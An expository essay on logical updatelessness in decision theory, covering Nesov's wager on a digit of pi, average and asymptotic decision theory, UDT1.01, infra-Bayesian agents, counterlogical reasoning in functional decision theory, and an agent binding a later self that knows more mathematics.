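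Suppose the predictor in Nesov's wager uses only odd digits for the first 10 problems, only even digits up to problem 100, only odd digits up to problem 1,000, and so on. The average from always paying then keeps swinging between about 900 and 0, so it has no limit and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Which digits belong in the sequence?

Now let problem n be Nesov's wager on the nth decimal digit of pi, with the same stakes as before.

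| Problems in the sequence | Average from refusing | Average from paying |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 digits (7 odd) | 0 | +670 |
| First 50 digits (30 odd) | 0 | +560 |
| First 100 digits (49 odd) | 0 | +439 |
| All digits, if half are odd in the long run | 0 | +450 |
| Only the even digits | 0 | −100 |

With a margin of 10, an agent that begins by refusing switches to paying at the second digit and does not switch back in the first 100 digits. If the long-run average is anywhere near 450, it also pays on the 10,000th digit, even though it knows that digit is 8.

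In the last row, the sequence contains only the problems on which the predictor asks for money, and the agent refuses. One could defend this sequence by saying that the predictor goes through the procedure only when it stands to gain. But Demski points out that the agent may be facing the same situation in both cases, with only the sequence changed. He concludes that the sequence plays a role similar to the prior's, because it sets the range of possibilities the agent should prepare for.

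The arithmetic supports him. The share of odd digits in the sequence replaces the agent's probability for an odd digit, and the threshold for paying is still 1/11. Deciding which sequence the agent should use is therefore as hard as deciding which prior it should have.

Demski suggests choosing the broader sequence when there is no reason to do otherwise. With pi, this leads the agent to pay. In the wager on whether a number near 10^20 is prime, it leads the agent to refuse, because paying averages −76 over all numbers of about that size but +5 over those not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The rule therefore does not always lead to the more updateless-looking answer, and it sets no limit on how broad a sequence should be. Demski would have liked a universal sequence of problems, but did not expect anyone to find a good one soon.

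Demski thought the agent might be able to do well on many sequences at once if none of them were contained in another. That restriction excludes the case that matters here, since the sequence of even digits is contained in the sequence of all digits.

One commenter described the averaging as a way of introducing artificial uncertainty about mathematics, and asked whether it amounted to "un-updating", which means picking a particular fact and returning the inductor to its state before it learned that fact. Demski thought it did not, because his agent uses the inductor's latest estimates throughout and acts more as if it did not know which problem in the sequence it was facing.

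This is an advantage over policy selection, whose agent may have to rely on prices from a day when the inductor knew very little. But it does not answer the objection that Nesov's predictor appears only once. An agent that knows the digit can still ask why it should give up 100 for the sake of problems it will never face.

Demski doubted that anyone could remove the margin or the restriction to a finite list of policies. (The margin can be zero if only one policy is optimal.) He still thought this was the right kind of approach, because a guarantee of converging on the best policy seemed about the most one could hope for from a decision theory that allows for logical uncertainty.

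### Using the best estimate for the problem at hand

Asymptotic decision theory also uses a finite list of policies and looks for good results in the long run, but it judges a policy by its expected utility on the *current* problem. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with several models of its environment. Each model is a function that takes a policy and returns a utility. The agent then chooses in three steps.

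1. It discards any model that, with the agent itself put in, fails to match the utility the agent actually gets.
2. It estimates how much it could earn according to each remaining model, and selects the most favourable.
3. It follows the policy that looks best in that model.

If the chosen model was too optimistic, the agent earns less than the model predicted, and the model becomes less likely to pass the next check. The agent does not need to explore by acting at random. It also takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor, because the correct model compares what the policies "always take one box" and "always take both" would earn when the predictor can foresee which one the agent follows.

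The same agent refuses to pay on a logical coin. Once it has learned from its inductor that the digit is even, it estimates that paying yields −100 on this problem and refusing yields 0. An agent using average decision theory has the same knowledge of pi but compares average payoffs over many problems, which are 450 for paying and 0 for refusing.

The theory's optimism also becomes dangerous if the list of models is infinite. Suppose that pressing a button always gives an electric shock, but for every number k the agent has a model in which the shocks stop after k presses and rewards follow. However many shocks the agent has received, in some model the next press still brings a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

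The original paper on the theory claimed that the agent would do at least as well as every policy on its list. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* rejects the proof and offers a counterexample. A predictor predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts 1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra 10 to the agent. The agent takes each box about half the time and averages about 5. A policy of always taking the plain box would average about 500, because the predictor responds to the agent's choices rather than the policy's. A reader replied that the original agent is defined by a limit that may not be computable, in which case no environment could contain a copy of the agent to use for prediction.

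Other learning methods also have trouble with the wager, for a reason unrelated to logical inductors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the reward from each action and prefers the actions with the highest estimates. They proved that such an agent can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one in which every action is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Paying in the mugging is not ratifiable, because if the predictor already expects the agent to pay, refusing when asked saves 100 and loses nothing. The learner therefore cannot settle on paying, even if the predictor uses an ordinary coin and the wager is repeated forever. Average decision theory avoids this by comparing whole policies, which it can do only because Demski assumed that the agent knows what the other policies would have earned.

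### Limiting how far one decision reaches

An agent that had to learn all this for itself would face an enormous number of policies. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 situations in which it might act, and so 2^1023 policies. A predictor could reward exactly one of them and punish the rest, so no method can learn to do well in every environment.

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on updateless choice for agents with limited computing power, restricts the environments to make learning possible. The main assumption, *local affineness*, is that changing what the agent does in one situation has the same effect on the probability of a later observation, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Under this assumption, about four million numbers are enough to describe an environment in the ten-step example. If the agent tracks only how its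 actions affect expected utility, and not every probability, it needs about two thousand.

The assumption also makes *influence* measurable. If switching an action in one situation changes the probability of an observation in another by 3 percentage points, the influence is 0.03. As a rough guide, Diffractor compares an action's influence on the agent's starting point with the probability that the agent reaches the situation where it would take that action. The agent mostly acts on its early beliefs when the influence is larger, and on its present beliefs when the probability is larger.

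One worry is that an updateless agent will follow its early mistakes forever. Suppose the agent initially believes that something punished it at the beginning unless it follows one exact policy for the rest of its life. Every later action then appears to have great influence, and no evidence can refute the agent's belief about what would have happened if it had acted differently. A stronger form of local affineness rules out such large influence everywhere by requiring probabilities to stay between 0 and 1 under every policy. If every action had great influence, some policy would push a probability above 1. Diffractor says this condition comes close to ensuring that an agent expects to defer to a past self no more than once, though it may keep deferring in situations it considered very improbable.

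Local affineness does not make the best policy easy to find. In one of Diffractor's examples, an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which yields 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise. If the agent fights with probability p, the monster is also prepared with probability p. The agent's expected utility is therefore 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p), which is highest when p is ¼. Diffractor's agent considers only whether fighting slightly more often would help. It fights if it believes p is below ¼ and takes the safe option if it believes p is above ¼, so p stays close to ¼ as long as the agent's beliefs about itself are accurate.

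UDT1.01 applies this idea of small improvements to the choice of algorithm. According to Diffractor, whatever the agent currently does in a situation, mixing in a little of UDT1.01 is at least as good as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. This is weaker than showing that UDT1.01 finds the best policy, because an agent can reach a point where no small change helps but a large one would. The proof also relies on assumptions that Diffractor considers worryingly strong.

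### Old beliefs that can answer new questions

The most useful part of UDT1.01 for an updateless agent may be its rule for choosing which of its beliefs, past or present, to use. The agent uses its present beliefs to judge how an action will affect the future. To judge effects on a branch that did not happen, it uses the last beliefs it held before learning which branch it would be in. In the ordinary mugging, these are its beliefs just before it saw the coin.

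With a logical coin, the same rule would have the agent use its beliefs from just before it worked out the digit. For a digit that takes an inductor 500 days to find, this could be day 499. Policy selection with the logarithm would use day 19 if the agent could run for a million days. The later day is better informed, but it is easy to identify only if the agent learns the digit all at once. The agent also doesn't always have to follow the old plan. It adds the effects together, so it could refuse to pay if paying turned out to cost far more than its earlier self had imagined.

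Diffractor's proof does not cover this use of the rule. In the proof, the agent plans for what it might observe in the world, such as the result of a coin toss, but not for the results of its own calculations, such as the parity of a digit. One could add those results to the plan, but choosing between the larger plans would take more calculation, and the agent would not have planned for the results of that calculation either.

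To extend the method to digits, the agent needs an earlier version of itself that can assign probabilities to statements it had never considered. An ordinary logical inductor can't do this, because on day 499 it has probabilities for only a limited collection of statements. Each of these may depend on all the others, so the agent can't later obtain the day-499 probability of another statement.

Diffractor's remedy sorts statements by length. A trader betting on a statement of length n may use only the prices of statements no longer than n, from the same day or earlier. It carries a limited sum of money from each length to the next. The agent can then calculate the price the day-499 inductor would have given a new statement by computing finitely many other prices.

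The agent must get more time to think about a longer question, and it could use that time to learn something new. Diffractor allows time in proportion to the length of the question. Writing the position of the trillionth digit of pi takes 13 digits and the quadrillionth takes 16, so the agent gets less than a quarter more time for a digit a thousand times further out. It can't calculate either digit, and would probably pay. If the predictor bets on whether a large number is even, the agent can see the answer from the last digit and refuses to pay. It may also refuse if the predictor spends several months reading out the position in pi as "1 + 1 + 1 …", because the agent will have had time to find the digit.

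In this version of the inductor, traders are not allowed to use the price of a long statement to bet on a short one, yet Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01 depends on such trades. Early prices for very long statements may also be useless. Diffractor had not managed to run UDT1.01 on a logical inductor, so the hope that the method would pay on a logical coin remains unproven. The series was planned to have ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but its index listed only five in December 2025.

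In 2025, Demski and colleagues addressed a related question by sketching conditions under which agents using several versions of updateless decision theory would keep their properties over time. Such results concern reflective consistency and leave open which sequence or early state an agent should use to judge its policies.

### Planning for the worst environment

The infra-Bayesian framework of Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replaces the single prior with a set of environments. The agent scores each policy by its expected utility in the environment that is worst for that policy. Because the worst environment can depend on the policy, the set can sometimes represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy.

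In the ordinary mugging, the set could contain one environment where the predictor expects payment and another where it expects refusal. These represent an accurate predictor only if the environment with the mistaken prediction is never the worst. One way to ensure this is to suppose that the agent gets an enormous reward whenever it proves the predictor wrong. Paying is then worth 450 and refusing is worth 0. This method fails if the agent could prove the predictor wrong only in a situation it has no chance of reaching, so it does not work for every problem with a predictor.

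Under Kosoy's rule for learning, an agent still counts the value of outcomes that did not happen. After seeing heads, the agent remembers that heads had a probability of ½ and that the tails branch contributes ½ × 1,000 = 500 if the predictor expects payment. It values paying at ½ × (−100) + 500 = 450, the same as before the toss. Diffractor observes that agreement between the earlier and later agent, usually hard to obtain, is easy to prove under this rule.

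The rule alone does not handle a logical coin. If arithmetic holds in every environment in the set, the digit is even with probability 1, so the odd case contributes nothing to the average and the agent refuses to pay. If the digit is random in the environments, the agent pays, but then someone has to choose their probabilities, which is the problem of the missing prior again.

Kosoy has sketched an agent that might learn such probabilities. It can ask a computer to run programs for a limited time, and it treats their outputs as observations, knowing in advance that the answers will be consistent. The agent would then observe the parity of a digit much as it would observe a coin flip. Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details, and the sketch does not specify what the agent would do in a mugging.

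In the same 2019 exchange, Kosoy and Demski disagreed about how far repetition can replace reasoning. Demski thought considering repeated versions of these problems would largely solve them, but he did not want designers to have to run the agent through each problem many times. He argued that an agent that understands the rules of chess should be able to improve by thinking about games it has not played. Kosoy replied that the agent must learn the rules from some sequence of experiences, and that questions posed without one may be poor starting points or make no sense. On that view, Nesov's single wager is incomplete until someone specifies the agent's earlier experiences.

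## What a predictor must assume when it imagines different mathematics

In Nesov's wager, if the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. But the digit could not have been even unless other mathematical facts were different too, and the wager does not specify which ones. Some researchers therefore doubt that logical updatelessness has any definite meaning.

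A *counterlogical* is a supposition that a mathematical truth is false. (Philosophers more often use the broader term *counterpossible*, which covers supposing anything impossible.) The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contrasts this with ordinary counterfactual reasoning, in which one imagines a consistent world with different physical facts and the same laws of logic. A counterlogical requires imagining that different logical truths hold, and nobody has a practical formal method for doing that.

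Some counterlogicals seem clear enough. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P = NP were true, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This still seems right even if somebody proves that P and NP are different. But in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so one could equally derive that the encryption would hold, and formal logic alone gives no reason to prefer either answer.

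### A lie that the agent can check

With an ordinary coin, the predictor can run the agent's program with the input "heads" and see what it does. The input may be false, but it does not contradict anything the agent can work out for itself. A comment under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes Martín Soto's 2023 draft report on why this method fails when the input is about a digit's parity. An agent that hears "the digit is even" may do the calculation, find that the digit is odd, and conclude that the predictor is simulating it. To prevent this, the predictor would have to alter the agent's calculation to match the false input. Soto sees no principled way to pick out which part of the agent's computation counts as working out the parity.

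Another commenter replied that some part of the computation obviously does this, so the difficulty is only technical. Diffractor had already argued in 2018 that a capable reasoner has no single such part. In a logical inductor, some traders calculate pi by well-known methods and others by methods that no mathematician has discovered yet. Some work on encrypted numbers, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some check their own work and report an error if anyone has flipped a bit. One family of traders could hide the digits in the price of an obscure statement for another trader to read.

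To deceive all of these traders, the predictor has to falsify every fact they could use to check the digit, then every fact they could use to check those, until it has altered all of mathematics. Diffractor compares this to an agent whose program relies on a standard way of factoring matrices. It makes no sense to ask what that program would do if matrices had no such factorisation, because too much else about matrices would have to change. The predictor could instead alter only the most obvious calculations of pi. The simulated agent would then have a mixture of true and false results, and its behaviour would depend on which calculations the predictor happened to find.

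The same commenter who thought the difficulty merely technical also suggested a way to avoid impossible worlds. An agent can't verify a long calculation all at once, so when it finds that the digit is even, it might be a deluded copy in a reality where the digit is odd. Paying would then bring real money to the original. But the agent has reason to take this possibility seriously only if the predictor runs copies with altered calculations. If the only risk is an ordinary arithmetic error, paying is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 1/11, and a few independent checks would bring it far below that.

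### Exploiting the false digit

An agent that can detect the lie can profit from it. Suppose its policy is to pay only if its own calculation gives an odd digit. If the digit is even, the agent's calculation agrees with the predictor, so it refuses and loses nothing. If the digit is odd, the predictor tells a simulated copy that it is even. The copy calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so the real agent collects 1,000. Diffractor considers this the best possible outcome, since the real agent collects the reward without ever having to pay.

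One reader objected that the wager is meant to use a digit the agent can't work out in advance. But the agent only needs to be able to calculate the digit by the time the predictor asks for money. The policy fails for a different reason, which is that the predictor may have altered the calculation:

| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd; predictor leaves the calculation alone | Digit is odd; predictor alters the calculation |
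|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | −100 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay only if its own calculation gives "odd" | 0 | +1,000 | 0 |

Let t be the probability that the predictor's alterations affect the agent's calculation. An agent that has not yet calculated the digit, and gives each parity a probability of ½, values the policy in the last row at 500(1 − t). Always paying is worth 450, so the agent should try to exploit the false digit only if t is below 0.1, meaning it is more than 90% sure that its calculation will be unaffected.

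Diffractor suggests that if an agent knows how the predictor will alter its beliefs, it could rewrite itself to pay exactly when its beliefs look altered that way. This works only if the predictor simulates the agent as it is after the rewrite. The predictor might instead reason that if the digit had been even, the agent would have known this before the game began and rewritten itself to refuse. In that case, the agent still gets nothing when the digit is odd.

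### Two agents with the same ability

Diffractor uses two inductors to argue that the problem is unfair. Both can work out that the digit is odd. In inductor A, most of the money belongs to traders that calculate pi in disguised ways. In inductor B, most of it belongs to traders whose calculations the predictor can recognise and alter. The predictor supposes that the digit is even and alters the calculations it recognises. A still concludes that the digit is odd and pays, while B concludes that it is even and refuses. In the real world, A therefore receives the reward and B receives nothing.

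Diffractor concludes that the predictor rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. The predictor changes the agent's prior by altering the traders. Demski called simulating an agent with altered beliefs unfair for the same reason. If a predictor simulates you as someone convinced that the Moon is about to hit the Earth, you probably can't control what that person does.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offers a standard for testing this conclusion. It calls a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. A predictor that fills a box for anyone who will leave the other box behind is fair, because how they reach that decision doesn't matter. A predictor that pays only people who choose options in alphabetical order on principle is unfair.

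By this standard, Diffractor seems to be right about A and B. They could act identically in every situation either might actually encounter, and differ only in a simulation where the predictor has changed some of their calculations. Those changes give the two agents different tests, even though one could say the predictor treats them alike because it rewards whichever of them pays in its simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that they can't yet define fairness precisely. If somebody keeps a copy of one agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, that agent always loses and others may win. The punishment depends only on actions, yet the game still seems unfair to the copied agent.

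Even if the problem is unfair to A and B, it may still be fair to other agents. Both inductors base their decision on what they believe about the digit, so altering that belief can change what they do. A logically updateless agent pays regardless of what it calculates, so it would pass the predictor's test with A's traders or with B's, unless the predictor also altered its policy. The example therefore gives an agent good reason not to rely on detecting the lie, but it does not show that a predictor can't reward agents that always pay.

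Diffractor accepts that an agent can handle such cases by policy selection or by rewriting itself, though not in a principled way.

### A predictor that is ignorant too

A reader of Diffractor's argument constructed a version of the wager without tampering. At first, nobody can tell whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even, but later everybody has enough computing power to find out. Before anyone can find out, the predictor estimates the probability q that the agent will later pay 1 if the digit turns out to be even. Later, if the digit is odd, the predictor gives the agent 10 with probability q. If it is even, the agent may pay 1. (The reader's version swaps odd and even.)

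If the predictor knows that an agent is certain to pay, that agent expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5. An agent that is certain to refuse expects 0. The predictor only needs to estimate how the agent will behave if the digit turns out to be even, which at the early time it still might. This estimate is an ordinary conditional probability and does not require imagining a world with different mathematics.

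By the time the agent decides, it has calculated the digit and knows that paying will cost it 1 and gain it nothing. As in Nesov's wager, it must still decide whether to follow the policy that looked best before the calculation. The objection about tampering therefore applies to predictors that already know the digit and imagine a different one, but not to a predictor that made its estimate when it knew no more about the digit than the agent did.

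### When to look at a clue

When the predictor does have to imagine a different fact, the agent can benefit from knowing which *other* facts the predictor will hold fixed. Diffractor illustrates this with two bits. An auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second bit matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, the predictor asks the agent to pay 1. If the second bit is 1, the predictor gives the agent 2, provided the agent would have paid if that bit had been 0. The agent can look at the auxiliary bit before it chooses a policy.

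Always paying is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. If the agent looks first and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so it should refuse. Each result is equally likely, so looking first is worth ½ × 1.25 + ½ × 0 = 0.625.

This assumes that the predictor keeps the auxiliary bit as it is when it imagines that the second bit is 0. The predictor might instead reason that if the second bit had been 0, the auxiliary bit would have been 0 as well. The same four policies then have different values:

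| Policy | Predictor keeps the auxiliary bit | Predictor sets it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Always pay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −0.125 | 0.625 |

If the predictor sets the auxiliary bit to 0, an agent that pays only on seeing a 1 never passes the test, so it gets no reward. It still pays in the one case in eight where the auxiliary bit is 1 and the second bit is 0. It would do better to pay only on seeing a 0, even though a 0 makes the reward less likely. For this kind of predictor, Diffractor advises choosing a policy before looking.

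From this Diffractor draws a general rule: the agent should update on whatever the predictor's supposition holds fixed and then choose a policy for the rest. Let x stand for the facts that the predictor holds fixed, and V(π, x) for the value of policy π when those facts are x. An agent that learns x before choosing expects

Σ P(x) × max V(π, x),

where the maximum is over policies and the agent takes it separately for each x. An agent that chooses first has to use a single policy for every x, so it can't expect more. This is the usual proof that free information never hurts, with policies in place of actions. Diffractor notes that the theorem does not quite cover logical induction, because it assumes ordinary probabilities.

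Demski's wager on whether a number near 10^20 is prime shows how the rule might settle how much an agent should calculate. Always paying loses an average of 76. The agent could instead check whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides the number, and pay only if none does. About 23% of numbers pass this check. This policy gains about 1 on average, but only if the predictor, on finding a prime, imagines a composite (non-prime) number that also passes. If the predictor imagines that 7 divides the number, the agent would not pay in the imagined case, so it never receives the reward and loses about 21 on average.

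If the predictor imagines that a prime number is composite, it can't hold the result of every possible test fixed, because every composite number has a prime factor. It has to decide which tests would come out differently. Diffractor's rule allows the agent to run every test whose result would stay the same, but the agent must somehow know which tests those are.

### Attempts to define the supposition

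If there were one correct way to imagine that a mathematical fact is different, the agent and the predictor could both use it. Most attempts to find one cover only the case where the agent's own program chooses a different action. Soares and Fallenstein test two methods on a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

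One method represents the shared program as a single point in a diagram, with arrows to both players' actions. The agent imagines that the program outputs "cooperate" and follows the arrows to a payoff of 2. If the program output "defect", the agent would receive 1, so it cooperates. The diagram can also represent an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

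This makes the comparison precise once somebody has drawn the diagram. It does not specify how an agent should recognise its own program when the opponent's copy is deliberately disguised or written in another programming language, or how a change should affect a program that merely correlates with the agent's. A predictor that changes a digit has the same difficulty with disguised traders, because it has to decide for each trader whether an arrow runs to it from the digit.

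Soares and Fallenstein's other method needs no diagram. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it checks whether any action provably leads to it, and it takes the first action that does. In the dilemma, it finds no proof that either action brings 3, then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2, so it cooperates. No computer could carry out the method in full, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of a good choice.

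The method can still go wrong. Suppose a program always takes Low, which is worth 1, although Medium is worth 2 and High is worth 3, and someone uses the method to find the program's best action. Because the program provably never takes Medium, every statement of the form "if it takes Medium, then..." is provable, including "if it takes Medium, then it gets 3." If the method checks Medium before High, it wrongly recommends Medium.

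This failure does not arise when the agent uses the method to evaluate its own actions. If there were a proof that the agent would not take some action, there would also be a proof that this action brings the best outcome. The method would then have to choose either that action, which is impossible if the axioms are consistent, or another that really does bring the best outcome. But this argument applies only to suppositions about the agent's own output. Once there is a proof that a digit of pi is odd, there are also proofs that the agent would pay if the digit were even and that it would refuse.

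Soares and Fallenstein are not certain that a satisfactory general method exists, or even that the questions are meaningful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the possibility that no counterfactuals are correct and agents simply invent them. It rejects this as a full explanation because people seem to use counterfactuals successfully in a way nobody yet understands.

### Functional decision theory's dependence on counterlogicals

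Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A function's output for a given input is as fixed as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, so every option except the one the agent will take is mathematically impossible. The agent must therefore reason about counterlogicals to compare its options, even in the plain Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

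They first consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function. This doesn't help, because the predictor predicts the function the agent actually uses. The agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting different behavior from that same function, which again requires a counterlogical.

Ideally, the theory would include an operation that takes any mathematical statement and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define one, so they require somebody to give the agent a diagram showing what depends on its function's output. The agent can then easily calculate that, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000. They think perhaps the largest open problem in the theory is how an agent could learn such a diagram from evidence.

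They describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. The comparison only partly fits Nesov's wager, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that has calculated the digit is considering something it knows is false.

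Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents do not need counterlogicals to use functional decision theory. "My decision procedure" can mean whichever procedure I turn out to have. A person who is unsure how they make decisions can suppose that their procedure recommends taking one box, since they might have had a different procedure. The supposition becomes impossible only if the agent is certain which function it uses. Kocurek thinks such certainty is rare in people but may be realistic for an artificial agent that can read its own source code.

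Nesov's idea of treating the digit's position as random avoids an impossible supposition in much the same way.

For agents that do need counterlogicals, Kocurek suggests looking for interpretations of the words that would make the supposition true, then checking what else would be true under them. For example, "pi" could refer to a number that differs from pi only in its 10,000th digit, or to one that differs in every digit from there on. The choice matters to an agent that has looked at later digits. Kocurek leaves it to context to determine which interpretations are reasonable, so the predictor would still have to choose one.

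*Operationalizing FDT*, a March 2026 post, tries to specify more of the procedure. The agent starts with a diagram of which mathematical facts depend on which others. To consider an action, it forgets everything that depends on its decision, cuts the connections leading into that decision, and then supposes that it takes the action.

The post tests this on a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who can predict what the traveller will do offers a ride to town, which is worth 1,000, only if the traveller will pay 1 on arrival. A traveller who is already in town and treats that as settled has no reason to pay. Under the new procedure, the traveller forgets being in town, because being there depends on whether the traveller's algorithm pays. Paying is then worth 999 and refusing is worth nothing.

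The diagram should show which facts become independent once one knows certain others, but an agent that already knows all the facts can no longer see these relationships. The post proposes three remedies:

- The agent could return to a state in which it did not yet know them.
- It could use the prices of a logical inductor from an earlier day.
- It could compare the arguments for two facts and treat the facts as dependent if the shortest arguments share some of their structure.

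The third option is attractive because the agent would not have to recover a state of ignorance. A commenter objected that it seems to detect only cases where one fact supports another, since a proof of one statement can never make another statement harder to prove. But facts can also count against each other, as "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" do. In all three versions, somebody has to guess the diagram intuitively and then check it. The post expresses a wish for a full formalisation that would remove this step.

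Even with a complete diagram, the procedure does not make the agent pay on a logical coin. The traveller forgets having arrived because the arrival depends on their decision. But a digit of pi does not depend on the agent's decision, so the agent remembers that the digit is even and refuses to pay. The author acknowledges that logical updatelessness would have to be added separately.

### A plan for unknown predictors

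To be reflectively consistent, an agent that doesn't yet know the digit must, like the AI in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, choose its later self's policy in advance. It must do this even if nobody has a theory of counterlogicals that defines what it would mean for the digit to have been different. If it leaves an updateful program in place, it has in effect chosen to refuse.

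To choose a policy, the early agent needs probabilities for the two parities and for what the predictor will do. Diffractor thinks the argument from reflective consistency is weaker than it first appears, because the early agent would want its successor to use any information that the predictor leaves alone. On this view, logical updatelessness has more to do with influencing the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

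The agent may not know which computation that is. In the two-bit example, let s be the probability that the predictor sets the auxiliary bit to 0 instead of leaving it unchanged. If the agent pays only when it sees a 1, its policy is worth 0.625 − 0.75s, which beats always paying if s is below 1/6. Paying only when it sees a 0 is best if s is above 5/6. Between these values, the agent should always pay.

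## Binding a later self that knows more mathematics

An agent that decides in advance how to treat predictors is giving instructions to a later self that will have calculated much more than it has. The problem of *robust delegation* is how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to do what it wants. In most examples, the limited agent is a person and the powerful one is an AI. The person has control at first, because people design the AI, but may find it hard to keep. Scott Garrabrant thinks an agent that is updateless about mathematics has the same problem with its future self.

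### The delegation argument

In the standard theory, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start, so it never becomes more capable. It does in effect all its thinking when it chooses a policy, which lists an action for each thing it might observe. Its later selves only have to look up the action.

An agent that is still learning mathematics can't write such a list. If 50 yes-or-no calculations might affect its decisions, the list needs 2^50 entries, more than a quadrillion, and the agent doesn't yet know enough to fill most of them in. It has to choose a program that will do more thinking later, and it can't foresee where that thinking will lead. Garrabrant's argument goes roughly as follows:

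1. In a reflectively consistent agent, earlier and later selves never want different things.
2. The only way to achieve this is to keep a single decision-maker in charge the whole time.
3. That decision-maker must be simple enough for the agent to run at the beginning, when it has little computing power.
4. The later self has far more computing power and must use it on behalf of the simple decision-maker.
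5. A logically updateless agent therefore hands control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

The need for a single decision-maker is open to dispute. A commenter on a related post by Garrabrant proposed fixing only the agent's values and letting its selves cooperate as unrelated agents would. Someone replied that nobody knows whether cooperation is possible so generally. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski sketches another way for an agent's selves to share a purpose without sharing a single set of beliefs. He treats the result of the coin toss as part of the question of what the agent should care about, and rules out a policy only if another is better whatever the answer. Paying in the mugging is worse by 100 if only heads matters and better by 1,000 if only tails matters, so neither paying nor refusing is ruled out, and an agent could refuse without conflicting with itself.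 Demski says he has not fully worked this out.

Sometimes the early agent does understand the program it chooses. In Nesov's wager, "pay when asked, whatever the digit is" is a program anyone can understand. The difficulty arises when the right response depends on results the agent doesn't yet have, or when the agent will face more kinds of problem than it can list.

A realistic agent has to delegate to a later self even if it will learn only about the world. Demski and colleagues point out that such an agent could not work out its response to every possible observation in one big calculation, and that it has to do some new work when a situation arises. Garrabrant's view that updatelessness about observations is comparatively easy therefore holds only for an ideal agent.

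The usual puzzles are a poor test of whether a reasoner can bind a later self that knows more mathematics. According to a comment under *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, problems like Agent Simulates Predictor require the agent to ignore certain information, but they have no later stage in which the procedure for ignoring it could benefit from becoming more capable than the agent that designed it.

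### Trusting the later self's beliefs

Delegation would be easy if the early self could trust the later one, and a logical inductor does learn to trust its own later prices. Suppose that on day n it estimates the probability of a statement, given that the statement's price on some later day will be above p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that once n is large, this estimate is at least about p. By contrast, Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system of axioms from proving that everything it proves is true. The inductor also expects its later prices to be about the same, on average, as its present ones.

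Even with this kind of trust, the early and later selves can disagree about what to do when faced with a logical coin. Suppose that on day 100 the agent gives each parity of the digit a probability of ½, and that by day 1,000 it will have worked the digit out. The early self accepts that if the later self finds the digit to be even, then it is even. But it still wants the later self to pay in that case, because an agent disposed to pay gets 1,000 if the digit is odd. An updateful later self refuses, even though the two selves agree on every probability given what the later self knows.

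To see where trust helps, suppose that the day-100 agent expects two offers concerning this digit. One is an ordinary bet in which it picks a parity and wins or loses 100. The other is Nesov's wager. It can choose one of three programs to act for it:

| Program | Ordinary bet | Nesov's wager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a parity without calculating; pay when asked | 0 | +450 | 450 |
| Calculate the digit; do whatever then looks best | +100 | 0 | 100 |
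| Calculate the digit and bet on it; pay when asked | +100 | +450 | 550 |

On day 100, the agent doesn't know which parity the third program will bet on, but it expects to win the bet because it trusts the later calculation. That trust is no reason to let the second program decide the wager, so the agent has to specify that its later self should use the digit for the bet and ignore it for the wager.

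### Does reflective consistency force the agent to be updateless?

The commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* who saw no point in studying reflectively inconsistent agents relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility. By that theory, an agent should accept a change today, if offered, that will make it pay in tomorrow's mugging, just as it should take the pill. The commenter concluded that reflective consistency requires full updatelessness.

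Another commenter reached a similar view through Savage's theorem, which says that an agent whose preferences among acts meet certain conditions will behave as if maximising expected utility. An "act" can be any function from things the agent doesn't control to things it cares about, so a whole policy qualifies. Single actions can break one of the conditions, because the value of an action may depend on what the agent would do in other circumstances.

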